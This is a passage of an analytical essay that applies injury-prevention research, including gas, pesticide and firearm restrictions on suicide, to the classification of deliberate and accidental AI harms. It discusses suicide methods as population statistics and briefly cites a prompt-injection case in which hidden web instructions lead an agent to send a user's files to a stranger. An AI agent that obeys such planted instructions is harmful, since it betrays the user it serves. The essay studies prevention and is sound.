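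Results from other countries are harder to interpret. The Netherlands removed carbon monoxide from its gas and nearly eliminated gas suicides, but its overall suicide rate rose by 31 percent between 1962 and 1973. In Scotland the overall rate fell by only 10 percent. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, attribute both results to a coincidental rise in other methods. This may be right, but they had used the English figures to argue against displacement, so the explanation is convenient for them.

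Lim and colleagues compared 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides, medicines and car exhaust. If substitution were complete, a fall of one death per 100,000 by the restricted poison would on average go with a rise of one by other methods, a slope of −1. They found a slope of −0.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14, and concluded that changes in deaths by other methods were coincidental. That conclusion seems too strong, because those changes varied far more between places than changes in deaths by the restricted poison did, and this variation could hide considerable substitution. The review provides stronger evidence that restrictions usually reduce deaths by the restricted poison than that people do not switch to other methods.

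The usual explanation for limited switching is that suicidal crises tend to be short. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* argues that restricting a method may delay an attempt until the highest risk has passed, and that more people survive if those who do switch use a less lethal method. New methods can still emerge later. *Suicide epidemics* reports that suicides by car exhaust rose in England and Wales between 1975 and 1992. This rise affected overall suicide rates less than the study's two other waves of gassing suicides, in England and Wales between the world wars and in Taiwan from 1999 to 2006.

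### Pesticides and firearms

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, 47 per 100,000, and about four in five suicides were by pesticide poisoning. Many small farmers keep pesticides at home. The government had begun banning the most toxic products in the 1980s, and between 2008 and 2011 it phased out three more that were causing a large share of the remaining deaths.

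*Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) reports that pesticide suicides fell by half between 2011 and 2015, from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, and that all suicides fell by 21 percent. Suicides by other methods rose by only 2 percent, but they had been declining before the bans, so the benefit looks smaller when compared with the earlier trend. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than the trend predicted, and 495 fewer suicides overall. The paper gives two estimates of the excess from other methods, 394 and 645 deaths, and the lower one fits better with its overall figure. On that estimate, other methods offset about two fifths of the reduction in pesticide suicides, which still leaves a large benefit. Rice yields rose over the period, so there was no obvious harm to farming.

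Much of the benefit came from more people surviving pesticide poisoning. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) followed 79,780 patients at ten hospitals. After the first bans, the share of patients who had taken pesticides fell by 18 percent, while the proportion of pesticide patients who died fell by 67 percent. Between 2013 and 2016 the government banned four much less toxic pesticides for reasons unrelated to poisoning. The death rate among pesticide patients then roughly doubled compared with the trend just before, though it stayed well below its original level. *Trends of poisoning types in Sri Lanka* (Rubbo, Rajapakse and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people had switched to more toxic products still on sale. Displacement can therefore increase harm if a ban removes the safer options.

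Rubbo and colleagues cite an estimate that Sri Lanka's pesticide bans from 1984 to 2012 prevented 93,000 suicides. They also note that suicide among men has been rising since 2016, largely by hanging, which hospital records don't capture. Accidents and exposure at work account for most pesticide poisonings in rich countries, while self-harm accounts for most pesticide deaths in poorer ones. Sri Lanka is much weaker evidence than the British gas case that one measure can prevent both deliberate and unintended injury, because the Sri Lankan studies don't count accidents separately. Removing the most toxic products presumably protected farm workers and children too, but nobody has shown by how much.

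Studies of American child-access prevention laws have examined deliberate and unintended shootings separately. These laws make gun owners liable if they store a gun where a child can get hold of it. *State Gun Safe Storage Laws and Child Mortality Due to Firearms* (Cummings et al., 1997) covers the first 12 states to have such laws. Unintentional shooting deaths among children under 15 fell by 23 percent. Gun suicides and homicides in the same age group fell modestly, but the changes were not statistically significant. *Association Between Youth-Focused Firearm Laws and Youth Suicides* (Webster et al., 2004) reports about 8 percent fewer suicides among people aged 14 to 17 where these laws applied.

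The effects may differ because a locked cabinet stops a small child who is playing, and may stop a teenager in a crisis, but doesn't stop an adult who has the key. Since adults commit most gun suicides and homicides, a law that works well against accidents among children will probably have only a small effect on deliberate shootings overall.

### Where the assailant goes in the matrix

Researchers have also filled in Haddon's matrix for deliberate violence, which requires them to put the attacker somewhere. Runyan, in *Haddon Matrix Applied to the Problem of Workplace Violence*, makes the victim the host and puts the assailant in the second column together with the weapon. This follows Haddon, who counted assassins as vectors. Some of the entries are:

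| | Host (victim) | Weapons and assailant | Physical environment | Social environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the assault** | Train workers to recognise potentially violent clients | Make weapons harder to conceal; teach clients to manage anger | Metal detectors, bulletproof shields | No solo working in high-risk businesses |
| **During it** | Train workers to signal for help | Less lethal weapons | Alarms, escape routes | Backup for threatened workers |
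| **After it** | First aid, counselling | Trace firearms, reassign violent staff | Access for ambulances, cameras | Insurance for medical care |

Several of these measures, including alarms, escape routes, first aid and access for ambulances, would be just as useful in a fire or a fall. Metal detectors, firearm tracing and anger management are useful only when someone intends harm. Most of the shared measures are in the rows for during and after the assault, while those specific to violence are more common in the row for before it.

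*Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies*, the study of subway bombings, instead groups the terrorists with the medical staff and separates both from the hazardous materials. The host column thus covers people in general, and includes the attackers' determination and ability as well as the responders' training. That may suit a panel planning a medical response. But it makes it easy to overlook the passengers, whom the bomb injures, and hospital planners can do very little about the attackers' determination.

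Putting the assailant in the same column as the weapon is practical because it encourages planners to ask how to keep the assailant away from the victim, reduce the force available and limit the damage. They can often answer these questions without understanding the motive. But the column then contains both an object and a person who makes decisions. Unlike a weapon, an assailant may respond to a safeguard, for example by using another entrance after seeing a metal detector.

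Intent can also affect how bad an event is. Nine of the 111 subway bombings in the study were suicide attacks, and they caused 136 of the 250 deaths. The emergency response is much the same for any explosion, but planners who prepared only for an accidental one could badly underestimate the casualties.

### Reducing opportunities for crime

In criminology, changing the surroundings instead of the person is called *situational crime prevention*. It means designing or managing an environment so that a specific crime becomes harder to commit or seems riskier to the offender. A steering lock, for example, makes a car harder to steal without anyone having to reform the thief, just as a guardrail can prevent an injury without anyone having to cure the driver's drinking.

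Clarke and Mayhew saw the British gas figures as important support for this approach. They argued that if removing an opportunity could prevent something as deeply motivated as suicide, it should also prevent many crimes. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a suicidal crisis may pass within hours, while someone who steals for a living will still need money next week and can learn from a failed attempt.

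Direct evidence on crime is therefore more relevant, and it is fairly encouraging. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They found displacement in 26 percent of the 574 observations in which evaluators had looked for it, and in 27 percent they found the opposite, a reduction in crime beyond the places or targets that the measure covered. When crime moved to nearby areas, it usually cancelled only part of the gain. Evaluators can most easily check neighbouring streets and similar offences, so they may well miss offenders who move to another city or take up a different crime.

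Bridge barriers are an example of partial displacement. Lim and colleagues cite research that found suicides by jumping fell by 86 percent at sites with barriers and rose by 44 percent at sites without them, for a net fall of 28 percent. The benefit has to be measured across both kinds of site, because data from the protected sites alone would greatly overstate it and data from the others alone would make barriers look harmful.

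### When a measure served both classes

Changing the gas supply prevented both deliberate and unintended deaths because the same substance, delivered through the same pipes, caused both. The change also left no dangerous version of the gas within easy reach. It did not depend on the cooperation of householders or people in crisis, and they could not undo it. Child-access laws meet these conditions only for people without a key to the stored gun.

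The size of the reduction also matters. When Japan tightened its limits on car exhaust in 1975, the fumes contained less carbon monoxide but were still lethal. As car ownership grew, exhaust suicides roughly doubled over seven years. Several European countries later required catalytic converters, which removed much more of the carbon monoxide, and exhaust suicides there fell by more than half.

Some measures that might prevent accidents did not deter people who intended harm. From 1972, people in Britain needed an occupational licence to buy concentrated paraquat, a highly toxic weedkiller. A licence can keep a dangerous product away from untrained gardeners, but it leaves the product in farm buildings where other people can reach it. Paraquat suicides rose from between five and ten in 1971 to 30 in 1977. In Finland, suicides from another pesticide fell substantially after a similar rule.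 But Lim and colleagues found that pesticide suicides fell more often after bans than after licensing, and *Paraquat at 63* describes governments that first restricted buyers and later banned the product.

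## Whether sorting by intent hides shared intervention points

Britain's gas conversion prevented both suicides and accidental deaths because both depended on the same gas. If deliberate and unintended AI harms also have points in common, sorting them by intent might lead people to miss measures that work there. The argument has four steps:

1. Deliberate and unintended AI harms often pass through the same steps.
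2. Sorting by intent gives each class of harm its own team, budget and rules.
3. Each team then undervalues a measure whose benefit falls partly on the other team's class.
4. Organisations therefore neglect shared measures.

Individual cases support the claim that misuse and accidents share steps where harm could be prevented, but we can't yet tell from studies of AI incidents how common those steps are. There is reasonable evidence that expertise and rules are divided by intent, but much less that budgets are. The claim that teams undervalue shared measures is plausible but has little evidence behind it, and the conclusion that organisations neglect those measures depends on it.

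### How often the two kinds of harm share a step

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 publicly reported incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, all involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. For each incident, two researchers recorded what the system produced, who suffered, what the harm was and every failure that contributed to it. They practised together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Because an incident could be assigned several failures, the method could in principle show where deliberate and unintended causes contributed to the same incident.

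Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, or 40 percent, more than any other failure. The next most common were problematic collection or use of data (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI (80) and hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact (56). Improper use, in which someone relies on AI for professional work without properly checking the output, contributed to 23.

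The clearest combination of failures involved fake court citations. A chatbot invented legal cases, and someone presented them to a court without looking them up. Li and colleagues recorded both hallucination and improper use, and judged that both were necessary for the harm. In a preprint of the study, they infer that preventing either might have prevented the harm. They favour teaching the public more about AI, and mention a Canadian lawyer who said she hadn't realised that ChatGPT could make things up.

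The citations show that one harm can have several intervention points, but both failures count as unintended, since neither required anyone to be trying to deceive the court. Careless and dishonest lawyers would share a later intervention point, when the court receives the document. It seems very plausible that a clerk who looks up every cited case would catch an invented one from either kind of lawyer, though Li and colleagues did not compare the two.

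Combinations of failures were also fairly rare in the data. The failure counts add up to 557 across 499 incidents, so if every incident had at least one failure, no more than 58 had two or more. That is fewer than one in eight, so the preprint's statement that harm "often" needs several failures seems too strong. But the coders were looking for the failures closest to the harm. They would probably not have recorded that a company lacked a second check on large payments, so the figure may leave out many of the steps that matter most for prevention.

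Some of the findings are evidence against shared intervention points. Hallucination was common in systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most common failure for every other kind of output. Malicious and undisclosed uses mostly hurt people who had not used the system, whereas faults from development mostly hurt those who had. Deliberate and unintended harms therefore often involve different products and different victims, so changing one model may not do much to prevent both. Any shared intervention points are more likely to come after the model has produced its output, when a bank makes a payment, a platform publishes content or a court accepts a document. The shared measures against workplace violence also came mostly late in the sequence.

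Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, comes closer to the question. Hoffmann works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. She identified six ways in which AI leads to harm from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, and then checked them against a random sample of 200:

| Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|
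| *Harm by design*: the developer builds the system to do harm | *AI failure*: the system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased output |
| *Misuse*: a user does harm with a system whose developer didn't intend it | *Failure of human oversight*: a person working with the system doesn't catch or overrule its mistakes |
| *Attack*: someone causes harm by attacking the system | *Integration harm*: a system that works as intended does damage in the setting where someone has put it |

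AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one. Somebody meant harm either way, so these cases still count as deliberate. Negligence and recklessness are harder to classify. Hoffmann describes intent as a spectrum and counts borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise, so some of the incidents on the right of the table may be there only because evidence of intent was missing.

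Several mechanisms can operate at once. An attack may enable misuse, or a system may perform badly while its human supervisor fails to notice. Each of these combinations is either wholly deliberate or wholly unintended, but Hoffmann also gives a mixed example, in which a system built for harm malfunctions and does more damage than its makers wanted.

Two of her cases are better evidence of a shared step, although she discusses them under separate headings. TikTok sometimes removed a post automatically once enough users had reported it, and trolls exploited this by reporting posts from minority creators. The penalties grew with each report, even if the creator appealed and won. In Arkansas, an algorithm allocated hours of home care to people with disabilities. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19 percent of beneficiaries.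 Neither the state agency nor the supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

The trolls acted on purpose and the Arkansas errors were unintended, but the people affected needed much the same remedy, a quick way to have a person review the decision and undo its effects. Hoffmann recommends complaint procedures with human review when she discusses AI failures, but her advice on misuse is mostly about restricting what models produce and who can use them. She doesn't claim to list every remedy, so she wouldn't necessarily reject human review for misuse. Still, her discussion shows how a useful measure can end up under only one heading.

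Hoffmann's advice on attacks may also help prevent accidents. She recommends that developers assume attackers will compromise part of a system and avoid making important outputs depend on a single input. Researchers have shown they could trick Tesla's Autopilot into steering towards oncoming traffic, and cars with driver assistance have crashed with no attacker involved. A second, independent reading of the road might help in both situations.

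The largest set of coded incidents can't show overlap, because each incident received exactly one type of risk. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three databases and compared 1,901 of them with the risks that companies had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Language models did most of the coding, and agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. In close calls, the first rule was to ask who drove the harm. An incident counted as misuse if a person deliberately used AI to harm someone, and as misinformation or system failure if the system failed on its own. If a bank's voice-recognition system wrongly accepted a cloned voice, the case would presumably count only as fraud.

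Misuse makes up 43 percent of the 9,001 incidents but only 8 percent of the 1,901. One reason is that in 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, the coders could not name any organisation that had provided or deployed the AI system. Anyone who looked only to AI companies for prevention would have nobody to approach in those cases, although a bank or a platform might have been able to act.

Most public records lack the detail needed to find out how often deliberate and unintended harms share a step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the main databases depend on news articles and voluntary reports. These databases may put two car crashes in the same category because the injuries and the technical cause were similar, even though different things on the road triggered them. Researchers would first need to list every point in each incident at which someone could have intervened,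 then compare deliberate harms with unintended ones.

### Separate specialists, rules and records

Google DeepMind and injury researchers have both divided their work largely by intent. Hoffmann gives good reasons for some of this division. Security practices can reduce misuse and attacks, but they don't prevent harm from a working system used in the wrong setting. Performance tests can reduce errors, but they don't make a human supervisor more attentive.

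Rules differ as well. Allmendinger and colleagues note that American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so a deepfake scam advertisement costs its victims much more than it costs the platform. A company is more exposed to liability when its own product fails. Budgets are harder to assess, because none of these studies reports how AI companies or regulators divide their safety spending. American injury research did divide its funding by intent, so a similar division is plausible for AI but not established.

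Incident records are much less tied to intent than the argument assumes. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes and has no single official one. Some schemes classify incidents by cause and others by harm. Intent is one of three questions in the causal scheme, which comes from the AI Risk Repository. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which covers AI agents, links each incident within its scope to one or more technical mechanisms. *RiskNet* (2026), a large dataset of news reports, records intention alongside the entity responsible, the timing and the subject area.

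Still, sorting incidents by subject area can also sort them by intent. The three most common areas in *RiskNet* are lack of capability or robustness (20 percent of incidents), cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (18 percent), and fraud and manipulation (12 percent). Allmendinger and colleagues use much the same list, and their coders had to decide who drove the harm before choosing a heading, even though the headings sound like kinds of harm. A researcher who looked up "fraud" in such a dataset would not find payments misdirected by a system error.

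Sorting by intent may also not be the cause of the division of labour. Security specialists and reliability engineers had different training long before anyone wrote a taxonomy of AI risks, and the taxonomies may reflect that. If so, new labels would change little unless someone also gave the two groups a reason to consider each other's losses.

### An invented example

A simple example shows how two sensible teams could pass over the best measure. The numbers are invented. Suppose an organisation suffers 100 equally costly losses a year, of which 60 are deliberate and 40 unintended. One team is responsible for each class. Three measures are available at the same price:

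- A stops half of the deliberate losses and none of the others.
- B stops half of the unintended losses and none of the others.
- S, the shared measure, stops 35 percent of both.

The team that handles deliberate losses chooses A, which prevents 30 of them, over S, which prevents 21. The other team chooses B, which prevents 20 of its losses, over S, which prevents 14. Each team has chosen correctly for the losses it counts. The table shows the totals, assuming that the measures work independently, so that S stops 35 percent of whatever A or B misses.

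| Measures | Deliberate losses prevented | Unintended losses prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| S | 21 | 14 | 35 |
| A and B | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A and S | 40.5 | 14 | 54.5 |
| B and S | 21 | 27 | 48 |
| A, B and S | 40.5 | 27 | 67.5 |

If the organisation can adopt only one measure, S is the best choice because it prevents 35 losses, compared with 30 for A and 20 for B. If it can adopt two, A and S together prevent 54.5 losses, while A and B prevent 50. Choosing A and S requires the team responsible for unintended losses to give up B and accept six more of those losses so that the other team can prevent another 10.5. It has no reason to do this if its managers judge it only on unintended losses.

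The advantage is modest, and it depends on S working reasonably well against people who may try to get round it. Suppose S still stops 35 percent of unintended losses but a smaller share of deliberate ones. If that share is below about 27 percent, S alone prevents fewer losses than A alone. If it is below 20 percent, adding S to A prevents fewer losses than adding B to A. The 20 percent threshold follows because S prevents 14 unintended losses and B prevents 20, so S has to stop six of the 30 deliberate losses that A leaves to match B.

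Attackers might also adapt to A, which would strengthen the case for S. If A stopped only 30 percent of deliberate losses, 42 would remain, and S would need to stop only about 14 percent of these to be a better addition to A than B is. An analyst who allows for displacement when assessing the shared measure therefore also needs to allow for it when assessing the specialised one.

Assuming that the measures work independently is also generous. If S stopped only deliberate losses that A would have stopped anyway, the two together would prevent 44, fewer than A with B. For example, two checks that both depend on recognising a fake voice may well fail on the same calls, while a voice check and a payment delay are less likely to fail together.

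The best single measure also depends on what share of losses is deliberate. S prevents 35 losses regardless of that share, so it beats both A and B when between 30 and 70 percent of losses are deliberate. Misuse falls within that range, at about 40 percent of incidents in both Li and colleagues' data and Allmendinger and colleagues' larger collection. However, some incidents cause more harm than others, and media coverage affects which ones reach a database. The databases also differ in what they count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which gathers and sorts news reports automatically.

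AI agents are probably outside the range. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, many of them attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products. Of the 72 that caused harm in real use, 62 had no attacker. With that mix, B would prevent about 43 losses in 100 and S would still prevent only 35, so a specialised measure against unintended harm would be the better single choice.

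The mix can also change quickly. Across the whole catalogue, incidents without an adversary rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with one rose from 50 to 59. The adversarial share therefore fell from 79 to 43 percent. An organisation with the invented measures above would have chosen A on the 2025 figures and S on the 2026 ones. Because the catalogue includes demonstrations as well as real harm, this shift is more a reason to keep checking the mix than a basis for choosing measures.

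### Whether real teams behave this way

The arithmetic shows that teams could neglect a shared measure, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Such evidence would require a record of the options teams considered, with estimates of how much harm from misuse and from accidents each option would prevent.

The disclosures that Allmendinger and colleagues studied give a modest hint. American companies must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In 33 percent of system failures and 42 percent of frauds and scams, the companies involved had never disclosed the relevant type of risk. When they did disclose the risk behind a safety failure, they usually described only the harm to themselves from fines, lawsuits or lost sales.

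When judging a shared measure, a platform that thinks this way would give full weight to preventing its own failures and much less to protecting other people from fraud. But disclosure is different from spending, and the gap between 33 and 42 percent is fairly small. The cause also seems to be more about who pays for the harm than how it is labelled. Making the platform bear some of the fraud victims' losses might help even if its two teams stayed separate, while merging the teams would not help much if the victims still bore the losses.

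The problem in the invented example is easy to solve within one organisation. A manager responsible for all 100 losses can see that A with S is better than A with B, and can tell the teams to buy that combination. The teams could also agree to this between themselves, because one gains more than the other gives up. The shared measure is more likely to be neglected when the two classes belong to different organisations, or when no one has listed it. The complaint procedure in Hoffmann's report is an example of the second case, because someone who consults only the advice on misuse won't come across it.

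### The dispute over the distinction itself

Some critics think the categories themselves are at fault, not just how organisations use them. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines Bob, who is considering an AI system to plan his company's strategy. The system will make his business thrive, but he suspects that if everyone buys such systems, they will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as companies buy petrol vehicles despite climate change. Eventually the systems devote all the resources in the universe to keeping 21st-century businesses nominally successful.

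Bob knowingly chose this, so it looks like misuse. The AI systems' values prevailed, so it also looks like *misalignment*, which Grace uses for bad outcomes that the AI wants and its makers don't. The makers or legislators who left the decision to Bob may have done so by accident. Grace concludes that outcomes result from several interacting choices, and that attributing them to one party's values doesn't always make sense. Like the fake citations, this disaster has two necessary causes, so removing either would prevent it. Because it is a thought experiment, it shows that the categories can overlap but not how often they do.

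*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) is about existential risk, especially human extinction. Krueger expects most of this risk to come from reckless deployment by people who will accept some danger to others for a large personal benefit. He argues that calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable and lets developers off too lightly, while calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted to destroy the world. After some readers defended the word "accident", he added that he objected mainly to treating the two terms as a dichotomy.

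Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's four-part scheme, disagreed with Krueger about the word "accident". He wrote that when a company has released a product, "accident" often does assign blame, as it did to Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" can suggest that nobody in particular was at fault. He did not say whether the distinction itself was useful. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers only needed to be more careful, even though incentives would still push them to be less careful.

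Steven Byrnes defended a distinction based on intent as useful. He wanted to separate an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. He wrote that newcomers often assume he means the deliberate version, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise. But he agreed that accident and misuse are "not a good dichotomy" for existential risk. For example, two countries might each use AI to win a war and wipe out humanity in the crossfire, even though both systems did what their designers intended and neither country was necessarily a bad actor.

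Rob Bensinger went further and called the underlying concepts "very natural", since the developers either intended the bad outcome or didn't. If a would-be dictator lost control of his AI, Bensinger would class the result as an accident, because what the dictator wanted would no longer affect what happens. That rule is reasonable for predicting how a disaster would unfold but less helpful for preventing one. Keeping the system away from the would-be dictator would have worked as well as making it controllable, but the label "accident" draws attention only to making it controllable.

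Another commenter, zeshen, gave the best practical reason for keeping the terms. Shootings in which someone mistakes a real gun for a prop call for better safety procedures, while school shootings call for better laws and security. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns, but conceded that the distinction might help in some very limited contexts. Hoffmann makes a case similar to zeshen's for AI incidents, arguing that separating intentional from unintentional harm helps identify whose behaviour a measure has to change, and that no single approach will prevent every kind of harm.

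In the invented example, S would not prevent 65 of the 100 losses, so an organisation that can afford all three measures should probably buy them all. The team that works on deliberate losses would still need to know about attackers, and the team that works on accidental losses would need to know about errors. But neither team has a reason to count the losses that a measure would prevent in the other team's category. An organisation can give them one, while keeping the distinction, by recording intent as one field among several and judging every measure by the total losses it would prevent.

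## Host, vehicle, event and exposure: defining the terms for AI harms

To compare measures across misuse and accidents, an analyst needs to describe both kinds of harm without starting from intent. The Haddon matrix provides a way to do this, but its terms were designed for injuries caused by energy striking a body. They fit a driverless car crash, but a cloned voice or an invented court citation causes harm with negligible energy, so each term needs a rule for applying it to AI.

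### Matrices for self-driving cars and cyber safety

Injury researchers have adapted the matrix for cars that drive themselves but require a person to take over on request. They divided each factor into a conventional part and an automated part. For more fully automated cars, they replaced the driver with "the human", divided the vehicle into hardware and software, and divided the physical environment into the roads and the communications network. They also drew on the Swiss cheese model, which pictures safeguards as slices with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The person, the software and the network all help drive such a car, so a safeguard in one column can make up for a gap in another.

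Separating software from hardware is useful for other AI systems too. But these researchers were still studying crashes, so they didn't have to identify what causes the damage when no physical motion is involved.

*Lessons learned from 130-year of car and road traffic safety* (Kasbergen, 2020), a Leiden University master's thesis, came closer to that question. It is about physical harm that reaches people through computers and networks. Its main example is the failure of the Dutch emergency number, 112, in June 2019. A software flaw stopped the telephone operator from routing calls, three backup systems had the same problem, and nobody could reach the number for several hours. Dutch media later reported that two people had probably died because help came too late.

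When hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015, attention turned to who had done it. Kasbergen found hardly any coverage of whether the hours without power had hurt anyone. He asks why the difference between an accident and an attack should come first for people whose job is to prevent harm.

In Kasbergen's matrix, the host is the person using a digital device, the vehicle is the device, and the physical environment is the network. He had trouble finding measures for the event phase, and found none for the social environment in that phase. He concluded that the matrix has to be applied to a specific harm, because nobody can design a "cyber airbag" without knowing what it should cushion. Most of his measures are hypothetical because he had few records of physical harm to draw on.

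In the 112 failure, patients died of medical conditions that nobody treated in time, so the injury agent was the lack of treatment, not the telephone. The thesis obscures this by treating the device as both the vehicle and the injury agent. An analyst who writes down only "the telephone network" will think of more reliable software but may not think of other ways to bring patients and ambulances together, such as a second number on a separate network.

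Other AI-related work proposes acting at several points without using the matrix. MITRE (2024), an American research organisation, arranged safeguards for public chatbots by the steps of a user's interaction, also drawing on the Swiss cheese model. Tech Policy Press's *A Safety by Design Governance Approach to Addressing AI-Facilitated Online Harms* recommends measures for different stages of an online harm's life cycle.

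Nobody appears to have published a Haddon matrix for AI incidents in general, so the rules below are new, as are the matrices based on them for deepfake fraud and four other kinds of incident. Nobody has tested whether two analysts would fill in the matrices the same way.

### A rule for each term

The table applies each rule to an easy case, in which a driverless car hits a pedestrian, and to a hard one, in which someone gradually comes to depend on a chatbot.

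| Term | Rule | Driverless crash | Dependence on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Host** | The person or organisation that suffers the harm, whether or not they used the AI system | The pedestrian | The user |
| **Injury agent** | What does the damage when it reaches the host, named without mentioning AI or intent | Kinetic energy | Unclear: the replies, or the loss of sleep, company and other help |
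| **Vehicle** | The AI system, and the channel that carries the injury agent to the host | The car and its driving software | The chatbot and its app |
| **Technical environment** | Equipment and software that would still be there if someone replaced the AI system | The road, the crossing, the mobile network | The phone, its notification settings, age checks in the app store |
| **Social environment** | Laws, norms, incentives and procedures | Testing permits, pressure to launch | School rules, access to counselling, income from longer use |
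| **Event** | The period from when the injury agent first reaches the host until it stops doing new damage | From the impact until everything comes to rest | No natural starting point |

**Host.** CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* uses a broader category than host, the "affected entity", which can also be a place, a product or the natural environment. Under the narrower rule in the table, damage to a product counts as harm to the people who own it or rely on it. This rule leaves a gap, because damage to nature that affects nobody in particular has no host.

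One incident can have several hosts. In the Singapore fraud, criminals took the company's money and used a copy of its chief executive's face. A payment delay would protect the company but not the executive, so the two need separate matrices.

*The Agent Incident Registry* usefully records whether an AI agent acted, was the target, or produced something that a person then acted on, and it marks borderline cases as debatable. But a targeted system is rarely the host, because someone else usually suffers the harm. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions, and an AI agent that reads the page sends its user's files to a stranger. The attacker targeted the agent, but the user lost the files, so the user is the host and the agent is the vehicle.

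**Injury agent.** The most important of these rules is to name the injury agent without mentioning AI or intent, so that deliberate and unintended harms can share an entry. In the Singapore fraud, the injury agent was an instruction to pay that the company would have rejected if it had known the facts. Such an instruction can come from a deepfake of the chief executive or from an AI agent that misreads an invoice, so the two cases have the same injury agent, as accidental gas deaths and gas suicides did in Britain.

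The injury agent can also be a lack of something, as in Haddon's example of drowning. In the 112 failure it was missing treatment, and when an algorithm in Arkansas miscalculated people's home care hours, it was the missing hours of care.

Dependence on a chatbot is harder to classify. The replies may do the damage, for example by agreeing with whatever the user believes, and the developer can then try to change them. But the conversations may instead do damage by replacing sleep, friends or a doctor's appointment. Then even a chatbot that always replied well could do harm, and limits on use would matter more. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) lists the uncertainty over which source is responsible as one of the main difficulties in finding out whether chatbots cause depression. Until this is known, an analyst should probably fill in the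 matrix for both sources.

For an AI agent, the **vehicle** includes the model and the surrounding code that passes it information and carries out its actions. The agent's permission to delete files belongs to the **technical environment**, because the permission would remain if the company using the agent switched to another model. The distinction matters because the company can often narrow a permission within minutes, while only the developer can retrain the model.

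Some factors fit both columns. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. It is part of the system, but it also expresses a goal that comes from the task. The paper recommends using whichever category best helps to identify a fix. That is sensible here too, since listing a factor twice does little harm unless someone counts the entries.

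People can also carry the injury agent. A fraudster goes in the vehicle column, like the assailant in Runyan's matrix, but in a separate entry because people can adapt to safeguards. A lawyer who unknowingly submits a chatbot's invented citation to a court also belongs in the vehicle column, and the court and the client are the hosts.

**Social environment.** Technical and social measures can be hard to separate because software often enforces policy. For instance, a bank's limit on daily transfers exists both as a rule and as code. The practical solution is to enter the limit in the part of the matrix where someone would have to make the change. If the software already allows a lower limit and the bank's managers have chosen not to set one, it belongs under the social environment.

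**Event.** A crash is over in moments. In a payment fraud, the event starts when the false instruction reaches someone who can act on it and ends when the money has gone, which took up to two days in Singapore. An analyst could instead start the event at the payment, which would move a call to check the instruction from the event row to the pre-event row. Either choice is defensible, but an analyst who switches between them can't compare the rows of different matrices.

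If an AI system could have hurt someone but didn't, the case is a hazard rather than an event. *The Agent Incident Registry* likewise records harm as real only if a real party experienced it, so an attack that researchers demonstrate on a live product doesn't count unless it affected someone.

### Slow harms and the missing moment

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident to include any "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system leads to harm. This can cover slow harms, since a year of conversations in which a user grows more dependent on an AI system could be a series of events. But the definition doesn't specify when such a harm begins, and the Haddon matrix requires a starting point to separate the phases before, during and after the event.

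One option is to treat every conversation as an event. This works if a single conversation can do damage, as when a chatbot encourages someone to hurt themselves. It works badly for dependence, because each conversation may be harmless and the damage may come only from having hundreds of them.

The alternative is to choose a threshold in advance. Parikh and colleagues sketch a study of chatbot use among 13- to 17-year-olds with no previous diagnosis of depression. Researchers would follow them for 12 months, measure their chatbot use through questionnaires and phone logs, and record a depressive episode if a teenager scored 11 or more on a standard questionnaire or received a diagnosis. This would give the episode a date, but a somewhat arbitrary one, because a teenager who scored 10 the month before was probably already suffering.

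How the event is defined affects which phase of the matrix a measure belongs in. A limit on daily use is an event-phase measure if every conversation is an event, but a pre-event measure if the event is a diagnosis. The phase doesn't matter to an analyst who is using the matrix only to generate ideas, as long as the measure appears somewhere.

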